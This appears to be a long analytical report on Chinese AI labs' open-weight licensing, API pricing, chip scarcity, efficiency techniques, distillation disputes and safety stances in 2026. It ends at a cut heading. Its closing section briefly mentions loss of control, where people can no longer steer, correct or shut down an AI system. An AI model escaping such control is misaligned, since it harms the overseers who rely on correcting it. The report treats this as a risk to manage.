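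Labs have several ways to make their own service more attractive than the free copy. They can sell the model before they publish it, as Moonshot did with K3 for about ten days. They can also publish a version with fewer features. The downloadable version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max handles only text and lacks the million-token context window, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. On its download page, Qwen tells users that its cloud version has more features.

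Zhipu also sells a coding subscription, and MiniMax builds models to order. In September 2026 HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released an Arabic model it had commissioned from MiniMax. The model is MiniMax's open M3, further trained on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. AGI-Signal (2026), a writer on the Chinese business site TMTPOST, describes the deal in *免费的代价*.

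### Liang's ten-month rule

At the May 2026 investor meeting, Liang explained how DeepSeek sets its API prices. In Huxiu's copy of the transcript, he says a reasonable price is one at which a newly bought server earns back its cost in about ten months. DeepSeek's accounts spread that cost over three or five years.

Suppose a server costs 1 million yuan. Under the rule, it brings in 100,000 yuan a month, which adds up to 3.6 times its price over three years and six times over five. The surplus is not all profit, because DeepSeek also has to pay for electricity, staff, research and the chips it uses for training.

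The calculation also assumes that the server stays equally busy and that prices hold. AI prices tend to fall as better models arrive. If the server's income halved each year, it would earn 1.2 million yuan in the first year, 600,000 in the second and 300,000 in the third, for a total of 2.1 million. DeepSeek would still double its money but have much less left for research. A short payback period is partly a safeguard against falling income, and Liang mentions risk and earlier investment as reasons for it.

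Someone at the meeting objected that a ten-month payback was too profitable. Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices, but said a cut would achieve little because everyone who wanted to use the model could already afford it. If DeepSeek doubled its price, he said, customers would use almost as many tokens and revenue would nearly double.

Liang's claim is more plausible for AI use as a whole than for one company. A programmer who depends on a coding agent will not stop using agents if tokens cost twice as much, but may well switch from DeepSeek to a rival. The claim also makes his restraint sound more generous, since it means DeepSeek could earn far more and chooses not to.

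Three months later DeepSeek took much of that money after all. On 13 August it introduced separate peak and off-peak prices and raised V4-Pro's peak price from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (Zhou 周, 2026). Liang had told investors that his staff cheered when he cut one model's price to a quarter of its original level. If that model was V4-Pro, as seems likely, its original price was about 24 yuan, so the new peak price more than reversed the cut.

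If 6 yuan was enough to pay for a server in ten months, 27 yuan would pay for it in just over two, assuming the server was always busy at the peak price and the new version cost no more to run. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but DeepSeek has probably moved well away from the ten-month rule. A peak price also makes most sense if customers respond to it, at least by moving some of their work to quieter hours.

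#### The February 2025 figures

In an earlier disclosure, from February 2025, DeepSeek reported daily API revenue of $562,027 and a profit margin of 545%, according to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek calculated that margin by dividing its daily profit of about $475,000 by its daily costs of about $87,000. Measured the usual way, as a share of revenue, the margin was about 85%.

The revenue was theoretical, although ChinaTalk describes the money as earned. DeepSeek calculated what it would receive if it charged for every token at R1's price, but its app and website were free, its V3 model was cheaper, and it gave discounts at night. Its cost figure covered only the chips that served users, not research, training or salaries. The figures show that running an efficient model can cost much less than its list price, but not that DeepSeek was making $475,000 a day.

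Even DeepSeek's theoretical revenue would have been only about $205 million a year. In May 2026 Liang told investors that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all of the company's costs, including research.

### Who uses the models?

Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, which have over 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivative models. eWeek reported these figures in August 2026 in *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The number of users is certainly much smaller than 3 billion, because one company's servers may download the same files thousands of times. The derivatives are better evidence of use, since making each one took some work.

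Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of use on OpenRouter in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. AGI-Signal puts the share of all Chinese models at more than 60% by mid-2026. Chinese models still led the marketplace in November.

Some of this traffic brings in no money. In August Zhipu put a model on OpenRouter under the false name Ox Alpha and let everyone use it for free. It became the most-used model on its first day and served more than 500,000 users before Zhipu revealed six days later that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. The test gave Zhipu honest feedback from people who didn't know the model was Chinese. But it also shows that a lab can reach a high place on OpenRouter by giving away computing power.

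Open weights help foreign customers who don't trust Chinese servers. American companies such as Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean run Kimi K3 on their own machines, so their customers can use it without sending data to China. *On China's open source AI trajectory*, published by Interconnects in 2025, reported that many American companies preferred to start with open models, even when an API would have been easier to set up. Malaysia's national AI platform uses a Zhipu model, and Grace says Zhipu hopes to supply other developing countries with models they can present as their own.

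But OpenRouter's figures are weak evidence for this motive, because some of the traffic goes to the Chinese labs' own servers. Graylin thinks low prices explain the figures better. Open weights also don't remove all distrust. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian purchasing.

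### Free to download, but not to resell

When a company downloads a model and sells access to it, the lab that made the model earns nothing. Several Chinese labs changed their licences in 2026 to get a share of this money. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences allow any commercial use. The other licences in the table let people download the weights but restrict how some businesses may use them, so they are not strictly open source.

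| Model | Date | Who needs the lab's permission |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | August 2026 | Nobody (MIT) |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | Nobody (MIT) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | April 2026 | All commercial users |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | Commercial users earning over $20 million a year from the product |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Nobody, but very large products must display the name |
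| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Companies that sell model access and have revenue over $20 million a year |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Nobody (Apache 2.0) |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Companies that sell model access or AI work assistants and have revenue over $50 million a year |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | All companies that sell model access or AI work assistants |

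Moonshot AI's K3 licence, published with the weights on its *Kimi-K3* page, counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, not only what the group earns from Kimi. Zhou points out that a start-up with $19 million in revenue, all from selling models, would not need permission, but a giant cloud company would need it before its first sale. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt.

Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. The big American platforms are, but SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. The clause mainly affects companies the size of Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba.

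Moonshot has asked some partners for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. DigitalOcean's chief executive confirmed that his company had an agreement with Moonshot. He said such payments also buy help running the model and early access to the next one. Chinasoft, a Chinese IT company, has also disclosed a revenue-sharing deal.

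In late August Moonshot was also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to AGI-Signal, these talks are difficult because large customers buy cloud services in discounted bundles, so the two sides must agree on how much of a contract's value came from K3. Moonshot would also need to check how much customers used K3 without seeing their private data. Zhou concludes that the licences have so far brought the labs into negotiations, but are not yet a proven source of income.

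Software companies such as MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have made similar changes since 2018, tightening their licences because cloud companies were selling their free software. The Chinese labs' change also supports the explanation that they publish their weights to catch up. Moonshot asked for little more than credit when it released K2, but started asking for money with K3, a much stronger model that cloud companies wanted to sell.

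Not every restriction is about money, though. MiniMax's licence for its H3 video model excludes the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea. An employee said the American exclusion resulted from a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and the company blamed changing regulation for the European exclusions.

### Alibaba: open models for a cloud company

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that the company releases open models because they would increase demand for AI and therefore for computing power, which Alibaba sells. He also said that companies that develop models struggle to make money from open source unless they also own a cloud business.

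Alibaba's licences fit this explanation closely, because they let developers build almost anything with Qwen except a direct rival to something Alibaba sells. The Qwen3.8-Flash-Next terms restrict companies that sell model access, which compete with Alibaba's cloud. They also restrict general assistants for coding and office work, and list Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translation tools and shopping assistants are exempt.

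Alibaba's cloud business is a better reason to publish small models than flagships. A free model that runs on a laptop can introduce a student to Qwen, and the student may later become a cloud customer, but a flagship can earn money immediately. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that earlier in 2026 Alibaba kept both Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max closed while publishing smaller models, and links the change to turnover in Qwen's leadership. Kotasthane and colleagues are right that Alibaba publishes more models than anyone else in China, but it has usually kept its best model closed.

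Alibaba made an exception for Qwen3.8-Max, announcing on 3 August that it would publish the weights, one week after Moonshot published K3's. Alibaba may have wanted to avoid losing developers to a stronger free model, since a closed Qwen would have been harder to sell beside K3. It returned to closed weights with Qwen4-Max in November.

### ByteDance and Baidu: two companies behind the leaders

ByteDance, which keeps its main Doubao models closed, is a problem for several of the explanations. It has a cloud business, Volcano Engine, so it could profit from free models as Alibaba does. Its chief executive also admits that its language models trail the best foreign ones, so publishing could help it catch up.

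Doubao's huge audience may explain the difference, because it makes the attention from releasing free weights less valuable to ByteDance than to a start-up. Most Doubao users will never download a model or care where the servers are.

Baidu had a large audience through its search engine, and for years it kept its models closed too. It began to publish the weights of some flagship models only after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. A large audience is therefore not enough to keep a company's models closed if its customers can get better ones free from a rival. The timing suggests that Baidu was responding to competition, although it also sells cloud services, so it shares Alibaba's motive.

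Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says Chinese companies in general share their models because they cannot win with closed ones. His explanation fits Baidu and, in 2025, Moonshot, but not ByteDance, which chose to stay closed even though it was behind.

### MiniMax: an argument inside the company

In July 2025 Yan Junjie told a Shanghai audience that AI belonged to everyone. Nine months later his company, MiniMax, published M2.7 under a licence that banned all commercial use without written permission. Developers complained on the model's Hugging Face page, and Ryan Lee, who handles MiniMax's developer relations, replied there that "there has been real internal disagreement" over whether to open the model at all. He said he had pushed for publication and that this licence was the best result he could get.

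Lee said MiniMax imposed the restrictions because other companies had been running its models badly, for instance by compressing them too much, and users blamed MiniMax for the poor results. One developer answered that MiniMax could solve this by controlling the use of its name and leaving the model free. That seems right, and it suggests that the company also had commercial reasons. The licence for M3, two months later, was much looser.

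Lee had little to gain from admitting that his colleagues disagreed, so this is unusually good evidence that openness was not a settled conviction at MiniMax. Lee did not say which side Yan was on, but Yan controls the company and could have insisted on a freer licence if he had cared enough.

M2.7 is also evidence against the idea that labs publish their weights to overcome foreign distrust. MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad, yet it had the strictest licence of any of these labs. Most of its revenue came from its own apps, whose users don't need the weights.

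### Does Zhipu publish because it has to?

In the leaked transcript, Liang says Zhipu's openness feels forced, as though the company did not really want to be open. He gives no example, and he was talking to his own investors about a competitor.

Zhipu's licences are some evidence for his view. Zhipu released the first version of ChatGLM-6B for non-commercial research only. Businesses could use the next two generations free of charge but had to register. Zhipu began using the MIT licence for its flagships with GLM-4.5 in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek used it for R1. Zhipu loosened its terms step by step as its rivals did the same, so it may well have been acting under pressure.

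In August 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, even though Moonshot and Alibaba had introduced stricter licences and it could have followed them without attracting much criticism. This counts against his view that Zhipu was only following its competitors.

Zhipu mostly explains how it can afford to publish its weights. Its managers told investors that when a model is good enough, the company can set its own price for API access even though the weights are free. In the first quarter of 2026, Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% and use still grew by 400%. If both figures cover the same services, revenue from them rose about ninefold. Zhipu had also released a better model, so the growth does not show how customers respond to higher prices alone. In a conversation with Grace, the company said that it had fewer chips and less money than its rivals and so had to find other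 ways to make money.

AGI-Signal argues that Zhipu can give its weights away because its API brings in most of its revenue, 86.5% in the first half of 2026. Every free copy advertises the paid service. This explains why Zhipu keeps the MIT licence, but it doesn't explain the original choice, because the API brought in only 26% of revenue in 2025. Almost all the rest came from installing models on customers' own machines, and a free licence could have damaged that business, since customers might have installed the model themselves. Zhipu either expected its API to grow or thought it had little choice, and in the second case Liang would be partly right.

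### Does DeepSeek publish out of conviction?

DeepSeek's licence is the best evidence that conviction matters at any of these labs. DeepSeek published the new V4-Pro under the MIT licence in August, when it could easily have copied Moonshot's clause asking large cloud companies for a share of their revenue. It has probably given up some income, though nobody knows how much such a clause would bring in.

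Publishing the weights seemed to give up little in May, when Liang told investors that no outsider could match DeepSeek's costs. He thought Alibaba or Tencent would pay several times as much to run the same model. At the old price of 6 yuan, a cloud company with three times DeepSeek's costs would need 30 months to earn back the cost of a server, which is hardly worthwhile. At the new price of 27 yuan, it would need less than seven months. The August price rise therefore made it much more attractive for other companies to undercut DeepSeek on V4-Pro, which the MIT licence allows.

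DeepSeek accepted that risk, which a company interested only in profit might have avoided. But it may have done so because the high price applies at peak hours, when its servers are presumably close to full. If it cannot serve any more customers at those times, it loses little when some go elsewhere.

In December DeepSeek confirmed it would stay open, but said each model would need separate approval before its weights were released, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The new rule concerns safety and does not require other companies to pay. Commercial pressure will test Liang's conviction more if DeepSeek buys so many chips that some of its servers sit idle while cloud companies sell its model for less.

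## How do the labs decide what to scale when chips are scarce?

In May 2026, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors that he believed in scaling but could not buy enough chips. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu also believe in scaling but lack the means. These labs therefore scale up whatever needs the least computing power, such as a model's total parameter count, and limit the rest.

### How strongly do they believe in scaling?

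Liang sees no ceiling to scaling language models at either China's present level or America's, according to The Low Down's translation. He told the investors that when people in Silicon Valley say scaling has run its course, this applies to Silicon Valley, because Chinese labs have never come near the limit. He bases the size of DeepSeek's models on what its chips can train, not on what size would be enough.

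Yao Shunyu of Tencent told the AGI-Next summit that models for business customers kept gaining value as labs enlarged pretraining and trained on real tasks, with no sign of a slowdown. Tang Jie of Zhipu was more doubtful. He planned to keep scaling but called it the "dumbest way" to progress. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said labs might go from 30 terabytes of training data to 100 and asked how much they would gain for the cost. He wanted researchers to measure "intelligence efficiency", the improvement they get from each unit of investment.

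Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He was just as concerned that OpenAI and its rivals put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation, while deliveries to customers took up most of Qwen's. This makes the gap in computing power for research wider than the gap in chips. For example, if an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one and uses half of them for research, while the Chinese lab can spare only a tenth, the American lab has fifty times as much computing power for experiments.

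### Counting DeepSeek's chips

Huxiu's copy of the transcript mentions 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in addition to the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-class chips. Liang counts four Ascend chips as one Nvidia card, which makes the 16,000 equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia cards.

Liang was comparing the Ascend with Nvidia's newer B series, which is much faster than the H class, so the 4,000 can't be added to the 20,000. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks computing power, rates an Ascend 950 at about half an H100. By that estimate, the 16,000 Huawei chips are equivalent to about 8,000 H100s.

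| | H100 equivalents, roughly |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's stock, May 2026 | 20,000 |
| Huawei's allocation to DeepSeek | 8,000 |
| What Liang thinks it takes to train a model as large as America's largest | 100,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |

The third row converts Liang's estimate of 200,000 Ascend 950s, and the last two are Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia produces the equivalent of DeepSeek's 20,000 chips in less than eight hours. One American lab, xAI, said when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 that its training cluster had 200,000 chips, ten times DeepSeek's stock ten months later. American labs have kept buying chips since then.

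Liang's 200,000 chips would cover only the training run. He said DeepSeek could manage one very large run but could not do enough research beforehand to make it worthwhile.

A standard approximation explains why size is so expensive. The number of operations needed to train a model is about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Liang believes that the largest American model uses about 800 billion active parameters, though American labs do not publish such figures. Chinese models use tens of billions. Compared with a model that uses 50 billion, the American one needs 16 times as much computing for each token. Larger models also learn more from extra text. If the American lab uses 16 times as many tokens too, the whole run costs 256 times as much.

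### How scarcity shapes the models

Chinese labs can reduce N, reduce D, or make it cheaper to run the finished model. They do all three.

| Method | Example | What it saves | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | MiniMax M4 | Arithmetic for each token | Uses about one parameter in 41 |
| Compressed attention | DeepSeek, since V2 | Memory while the model runs | 87% to 95% |
| Linear attention | Moonshot's Kimi Linear | Time on long texts | Runs 6 to 10 times faster |
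| Muon optimiser | Moonshot's Kimi K2 | Training text | About half |
| Caching | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Repeated reading of the same input | 97% of input tokens |

**Mixture of experts** reduces N, because each token passes through only a few of the model's experts. M4 is less capable than it would be if it used all its parameters for every token, but it stores much more knowledge than an ordinary model the size of its active part. The chips must still hold every parameter in memory, because the next token may need a different expert. The method therefore saves arithmetic but needs a lot of memory and fast connections between chips. This explains why Chinese models have grown to trillions of parameters while the active part has stayed small.

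**Compressed attention** saves memory. While a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. In a long conversation, these records can fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version that the model can expand when needed. With the saving shown in the table, the same memory can hold eight to twenty times as much text, so DeepSeek can serve more users with each chip.

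**Linear attention** reduces the time needed to process long texts. In standard attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. A fixed summary can lose details, so researchers long considered the method inferior. Yang Zhilin's claim that Kimi Linear beat standard attention on long tasks therefore matters more than the model's speed.

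**Muon** cuts D, the number of training tokens needed, by about half, which according to the formula also halves the computing. For pretraining, this is like owning twice as many chips, but it doesn't reduce the cost of serving customers.

**Caching** helps most with agents. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and most of that text hasn't changed. During two hours of DeepSeek's traffic, the average request contained about 98,000 input tokens. The system reused saved results for 97.2% of them, leaving fewer than 3,000 to process.

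These savings can't be multiplied together, because they apply to different parts of the work. They also depend on engineers who understand both the model and the hardware. Lin said at AGI-Next that poor labs have to design the two together, while rich ones have little incentive to do so. He hoped Chinese companies might one day design a new model and a new chip together.

### Why half the core researchers label data

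Half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling examples for use after pretraining. Examples of this kind include programming tasks with a reliable test and experts' judgements of which of two answers is better. Liang told investors that good examples cost as much in China as in America, especially those that require an expert, so DeepSeek was starting with the cheaper kinds.

Liang's account of the problem changed during the meeting. In his opening talk, he attributed every difference between Chinese and American labs to resources, including the difference in talent, because researchers with few chips run fewer experiments and so learn less. Later, an investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on this stage of training after the funding round. Liang said it would, but that time was now the bottleneck, not money or chips. American labs had started much earlier, and Chinese labs had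 been working on it seriously for only about half a year.

Both statements can be true if American labs used their early wealth to get a head start. In that case, a sudden delivery of chips would not close the gap by itself. Liang expected Chinese labs to largely solve the problem within a year, so his prediction should be testable by May 2027.

### Distillation

A lab can also get training examples from a stronger model. It sends the model many questions or tasks, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to produce answers like the good ones. This replaces some of the human labelling and some of the trial and error that would otherwise take chip time. Many labs do this with their own models. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained on answers from its R1 model.

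On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

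In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It is a standard technique, but that does not answer the charge that companies broke their terms of access. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

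Distillation can't explain the designs described above, because a model's answers don't reveal how its attention mechanism works, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have published their own methods. Distillation could explain a good part of a model's skill at coding or using tools, where examples are expensive to produce and a strong model can supply millions of them. If American companies block distillation and Chinese models then improve more slowly, the American official's argument will look more convincing. But the United States is also tightening its chip rules, which could slow the Chinese labs at the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

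### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

Liang told investors that the only serious problem with Huawei's chips was that Huawei couldn't make enough of them. Many engineers would have disagreed, because for years the main complaint about Chinese chips was their software. Most AI programs depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and rewriting them for another chip takes a lot of work.

DeepSeek uses TileLang, a programming language in which engineers describe a calculation in general terms and a compiler translates it for a particular chip. Liang said programs written this way run only 1% to 2% slower and need much less code. He also expected AI to write more of this code in future, which would quickly shrink Nvidia's software advantage.

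On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released versions of six of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange between the two companies. Huawei has chips but no leading lab to show what they can do, while DeepSeek has the models but cannot buy enough computing power.

On 1 December DeepSeek released the Huawei Ascend code for DeepInfer, the system it uses to run its models for customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle a substantial part of the traffic for V4.1-Flash, and that the code is free to use under the Apache 2.0 licence. DeepSeek has not fully released some components, including the shared cache and the software that spreads work across many copies of the model, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*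 (2026).

#### How good is the Ascend?

DeepSeek also published a comparison with an unnamed rival chip. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) concludes from the hardware requirements that the rival is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) reports that an Ascend card processed input at 33% of the rival's speed and produced output at 42%. Users waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 205 on the rival chip.

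An Ascend therefore does a little over a third of the rival's work, although it has only 17.9% of the computing power on paper. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* attributes the difference to DeepSeek's software. The chip's memory may also contribute. The speed at which a model generates text often depends on how quickly the chip can read from memory, and Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950DT at half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300. If the work depends partly on arithmetic and partly on memory, the result should fall between 18% and 50%.

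In the same comparison, an Ascend card brings in 117.9 yuan an hour and the rival brings in 318.1. 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) notes that DeepSeek calculated these figures at its off-peak API prices. Epoch AI assumes an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. If the rival costs as much as a B300, each dollar spent on Ascends earns about three-quarters as much as a dollar spent on Nvidia chips.

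At 117.9 yuan an hour, a card brings in roughly $420 a day and would earn back $20,000 in about seven weeks. The true payback time must be longer, because the data cover only two hours, the card is only part of a server's cost, and demand will not always be so high. But even a payback time several times as long would meet Liang's ten-month rule. This helps explain why he told investors he wouldn't mind if a Huawei system cost two or three times as much as its Nvidia equivalent.

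#### Why there aren't more of them

Price matters little if the chips aren't available. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia will ship. DeepSeek's 16,000 chips are about 1% of that production. Liang said the large internet companies had received roughly ten times as many as DeepSeek.

Yao named lithography as China's main bottleneck. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC therefore fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. For now, Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit. The fastest AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which China has only begun to make in quantity. If Huawei used only Chinese memory,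 its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, Epoch AI expects the chips' weaker performance to matter more, which would make Yao's answer the better one for the end of the decade.

Liang describes Huawei as two years behind Nvidia, while Epoch AI says three to four. Liang compares whole systems, in which Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, whereas Epoch AI compares single chips. They also disagree less about the future than it seems, because Liang expected the shortage to last through 2028 and doubted only that it would still hold China back in 2031, and Epoch AI's forecast stops at 2030.

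#### What DeepSeek gains

DeepSeek says it released the inference code to help other teams use Chinese chips (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Liang gave investors a similar reason for buying Huawei's Ascend chips. He said the purchase was mainly meant to help Huawei improve its software, and that 16,000 chips were too few to train DeepSeek's next generation of models.

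DeepSeek benefits as well. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute, told Science and Technology Daily that each customer served on a Huawei chip frees an Nvidia chip for developing the next model. Huawei also has more reason to design its next chip around DeepSeek's tools if other companies adopt them.

Training a model on these chips is harder than running one, because training changes the weights constantly and requires thousands of chips to stay synchronized. 赵, citing several unnamed sources, reports that DeepSeek plans to train a new model on Huawei's next generation of chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. If it does so while Nvidia chips are still available, national loyalty or pressure from Beijing will explain the choice better than cost.

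### Nvidia chips at home and abroad

In May DeepSeek was still buying mostly Nvidia chips. Liang said the internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation. He did not say whose rules the chips broke or how DeepSeek got them, so this single sentence in a leaked transcript is weak evidence of any particular offence.

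Other labs rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which got around the export controls because the chips never entered China. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule began to close off this option. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence for advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. In early December Congress was considering still stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

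Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This is the worst case, because the American government could still grant licences and some data centres may ignore the rule. The estimate suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips and has not found a way to make up for lost computing power with better design.

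The rule affects the labs unequally. Liang says DeepSeek built all of its own clusters, so it has less to lose than Moonshot. Alibaba and Tencent have large data centres in China and bigger allocations from Huawei. A start-up without either may have to choose between training its next model and serving the customers of its current one.

### Would they still be frugal with more chips?

Liang gave investors two reasons for DeepSeek's interest in efficiency. The first was that his staff want to make AI cheap because they are ordinary people who know that users have to pay. The second was that a more efficient lab can train a larger model on the same chips. He thought other companies cared less about efficiency because large ones can add more hardware and start-ups earn less when prices fall.

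Moonshot has done serious work on efficiency with Muon and Kimi Linear, but it charges far more for its best model than DeepSeek does, so efficient design and low prices are separate choices. Chip scarcity gives every Chinese lab a reason to save computing power, whatever its leader believes. Those beliefs matter more when the lab decides whether to pass the savings on to customers, keep them as profit, or use them to train a larger model.

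Some of these methods would make sense even without a shortage. Google has plenty of chips, and its Gemini models also use a mixture of experts. A lab with twenty times as much hardware still gains from using it well. Scarcity changes how much effort a lab puts into such work and how early it starts. DeepSeek began its work after the United States had restricted chip sales, so the timing doesn't show whether the shortage or the general value of efficiency motivated it first.

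Comparing labs within China gives some idea of what more chips would do. The large internet companies have more chips than the start-ups, but in late 2026 the two best Chinese models came from two start-ups, Moonshot and MiniMax. The extra chips have not given the large companies a lead, perhaps because serving customers uses up most of their chips, as Lin said of Qwen.

DeepSeek may soon provide a better test of why it pursues efficiency. Liang said in May that it might start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026, or more likely in 2027. That would be about three times the size he was then working with, and the company has since raised another 105.5 billion yuan. If DeepSeek uses its new chips to train ever larger models and lets the cost of each token rise, its efficiency was mainly a way to scale on a small budget. If it keeps lowering that cost even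 when it can afford higher costs, Liang's talk of making AI cheap for ordinary people will be easier to believe.

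## How do the labs' leaders see the dangers of AI, and what do they do about them?

Liang Wenfeng hopes to build AI that can develop its own successor, but ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up at his May 2026 investor meeting. Less than seven months later, DeepSeek published a safety policy that lists self-improvement under *loss of control*, when people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Moonshot and MiniMax also took steps in late 2026 to make their best models less useful to hackers.

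### What the leaders have said

Liang's silence about the dangers of AI is weak evidence that he sees none, because he was raising money and the investors didn't ask about them. ChinaTalk suggests that he may worry less than others about where the race is heading. His theory that AI improves without a critical point would give him a reason, since people would have time to notice and correct problems. But he also expects AI to speed up its own development, which would leave less time with each new version.

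One of his senior researchers, Chen Deli, has been much more open. Chen represented DeepSeek at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. According to Reuters, he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He thought AI could threaten some jobs within five to ten years and take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty, and that technology companies would then have to act as "defenders". Chen had little to gain from this forecast, which makes it more credible as a personal belief. He did not explain how a company could protect workers from being replaced by models that any employer can download.

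Tang Jie of Zhipu argued in July 2026 that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, so Tang was also defending his company's business.

His argument is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. Moonshot similarly argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. A defender can use the same model as the attacker to find the flaw first and repair it. A model that helps someone make a pathogen may also help researchers design a vaccine, but testing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than repairing a program.

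Yang Zhilin has said the least about specific dangers. At AGI-Next he read out his model's answer that fear must not halt progress, but his company has since been more cautious than that answer suggests.

### Early promises and poor grades

Chinese labs had made safety promises well before 2026. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and Zhipu signed them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the commitments encouraged companies to define red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what to do if a model crossed one. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of voluntary commitments in China.

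DeepSeek released its V3 model that same month. AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI agents, lists the company's safety policies as "Unknown". The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu an F in its July 2025 safety index. In the December 2025 edition, no Chinese company scored above a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+.

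These grades depend heavily on what a company publishes, so they can underrate a company that does its safety work in private. In September 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks. The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no details of the tests. DIGITIMES also cited experts who said that Chinese companies kept such information confidential to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singaporean non-profit called the AI Governance Exchange, said that American labs, by contrast, have an incentive to publish risk assessments because doing so helps them raise money.

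DeepSeek had not yet told outsiders how it decided whether a model was safe to release, though it was not secretive in general. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records the company's account of the data behind V3, including an admission that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Moonshot removes hacking from the training data

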